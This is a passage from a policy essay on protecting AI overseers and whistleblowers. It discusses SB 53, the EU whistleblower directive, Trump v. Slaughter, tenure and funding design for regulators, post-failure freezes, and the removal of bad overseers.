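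SB 53 helps employees prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a judge for temporary relief before the case is decided. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for reports and regularly update their directors on those reports.

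The European directive is the only one of the three that explicitly covers directors and shareholders, so it could protect a board member who reports the company to a regulator. Like SB 53, it lets people go to the authorities without reporting to the company first, which avoids the problem Sri Lanka's dissidents faced. It may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco fired by her American employer.

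None of these laws clearly protects an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator such as METR. This is a serious gap, because evaluators may understand a technical warning better than a state prosecutor would. A legislature could close it by letting a regulator approve evaluators to receive reports lawfully and requiring those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. An approved evaluator could then pass on a warning without revealing who gave it.

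### Secure posts for overseers

Overseers need a different kind of protection, because someone who wants them gone may be able to wait for their terms to end without accusing them of anything. Suppose a five-member body has five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A hostile appointer would need three years to replace a majority, but at most one if all five served one-year terms. Members who can be reappointed also have a reason to please the appointer as their terms run out, and a single long term would remove that reason.

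An overseer protected from removal except "for cause" can be removed only for a reason the law recognises, such as neglect of duty. This protection does little good if the incumbent chooses the replacements. Venezuela's opposition had to bring its later petitions to a council whose new majority favoured Chávez. An AI oversight body would be safer if several institutions with no stake in the company it oversees each appointed one member.

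The oversight body also needs money that the incumbent cannot withhold. A levy on AI companies, set by a formula, would be better than an annual request to the people under investigation. But secure funding does not help if the body's head does not want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment.

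### *Trump v. Slaughter* and a new AI regulator

Since June 2026 the United States has been much less able to protect the heads of federal regulators from dismissal. In 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom the law allowed him to remove only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*.

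Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, including by making binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies in federal court. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution has no clause about removal and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for more than a century.

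In a separate case that day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition to invoke. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow and notes that the administration had not let the governor it fired argue her case.

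If Congress created a federal agency that could order companies to withdraw models, the president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. A company that lost to the agency could then lobby the president to replace them. The ruling already allows the president to dismiss the leaders of the FTC at will, and the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

Congress could still separate finding facts from giving orders. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. Congress's auditor, the GAO, is a possible model, since its head serves a single 15-year term and the president cannot remove him. A similar office could test AI models and publish the results, while an ordinary agency decided what to do about them.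 The president could still stop the agency from acting, but would find it harder to hide the evidence that it should have acted. The office might need a court's help if a company refused to hand over a model. Its legality would also be untested, because the examples Roberts gave of offices without executive power were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

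The Congressional Research Service suggests other safeguards, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority to vote for any action. These would make it harder for a president to turn a regulator against a company he disliked. But they would also make it easier to stop the regulator from acting, which would benefit companies under investigation. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board went months without enough members to decide cases.

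The ruling does not apply to the European Commission, state regulators, or private bodies such as Anthropic's Trust. California could therefore give the head of an AI agency a protection that Congress cannot, if the state constitution allowed it and federal law did not override the agency's powers.

### Rules for the months after a failure

Secure tenure protects overseers all the time, but some protections are needed only after an attempt to remove a leader has failed. One is to leave the evidence with someone else beforehand. A board about to dismiss its chief executive could give a retired judge a sealed copy of its reasons and documents. If the attempt failed, or if a witness lost her job within a year, the judge would pass the file to a regulator, so the accusation would survive even if the accusers were removed. Outsiders learned what was in the memo about Altman mainly because Elon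 Musk sued OpenAI.

The file might contain false allegations, or an overseer might use it to blackmail the incumbent. The judge should therefore send it only to a body that must investigate and hear the incumbent's reply, and nobody should be able to withdraw the file as part of a settlement.

Overseers also need a right to try again, as South Korea's opposition did when it promised a new impeachment vote on Yoon every week. The right does little good if the incumbent can stop the overseer from meeting. Premadasa suspended parliament for 25 days, during which the attempt to remove him failed. An AI oversight body's rules might guarantee it one more vote on the same grounds within 60 days, and require new evidence for any later vote so that it can't harass the company indefinitely.

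Finally, a rule could forbid any change to the overseer's powers or membership for a year after a failed attempt, except when a term ends or a member resigns. Suppose that 20 of the 50 an overseer would lose by failing consists of lost seats and powers. Without that loss, and with the other figures from the first example unchanged, its success threshold would be

(30 + 10) / (100 + 30) ≈ 0.31

This is below the 34 per cent chance of success that remained after one failure, so the overseer could credibly threaten a second attempt. A freeze of this kind would stop the OpenAI Foundation's board from reducing the safety committee's authority straight after a dispute, and would stop Anthropic's founders and employees from using a supermajority of votes against the Trust.

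A freeze could not have forced OpenAI's directors to stay in 2023, because they agreed to go. But someone other than Altman and the remaining directors could have chosen their replacements. A freeze might, however, prevent a settlement that everyone needs. If staff will return only once certain directors have gone, and those directors won't resign, the company may collapse. A court should be able to lift the freeze if the incumbent proves that the company would otherwise fail.

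### Removing a bad overseer

All these protections would also protect a lazy, corrupt or foolish overseer. Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* is partly about this danger, since he holds that officials stay accountable to the public only if an elected president can remove them. The public has even less control over Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors.

Letting an elected official remove an overseer at will is the quickest remedy, and voters can punish an official who abuses that power. But few people base their vote on whom a president has fired from a technical agency, and AI companies have far more to gain from lobbying over such decisions than any one voter has from watching them. Allowing removal only for cause, after a hearing, protects overseers better from that pressure. This works well against bribery and neglect, but it makes an honest overseer with terrible judgment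 hard to remove, because bad judgment is usually not a legal cause.

Another body could remove such an overseer by a large majority, say two-thirds. Neither the company nor its founders should have enough votes in that body to decide the result. Legislatures rarely impeach anyone, so this method may also leave a poor overseer in place for years, though a fixed term guarantees that she will eventually leave.

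Many bad decisions can be corrected without removing the person who made them. If an overseer blocks a safe model and a court can reverse the order within a month, the company gets what it needs and the overseer keeps her post. Removal is then necessary only when someone keeps making bad decisions or acts in bad faith.

Removing an overseer, by whatever method, should not cancel her existing orders. If a president dismisses the head of an AI regulator the day after she suspends a model, the suspension should last until its normal deadline, and an independent panel should decide whether to extend it. The president could still remove a bad regulator, but a company would gain much less by asking him to remove a good one. A bad regulator's last order would also stay in force after her removal, but for a month at most if orders had a 30-day limit.
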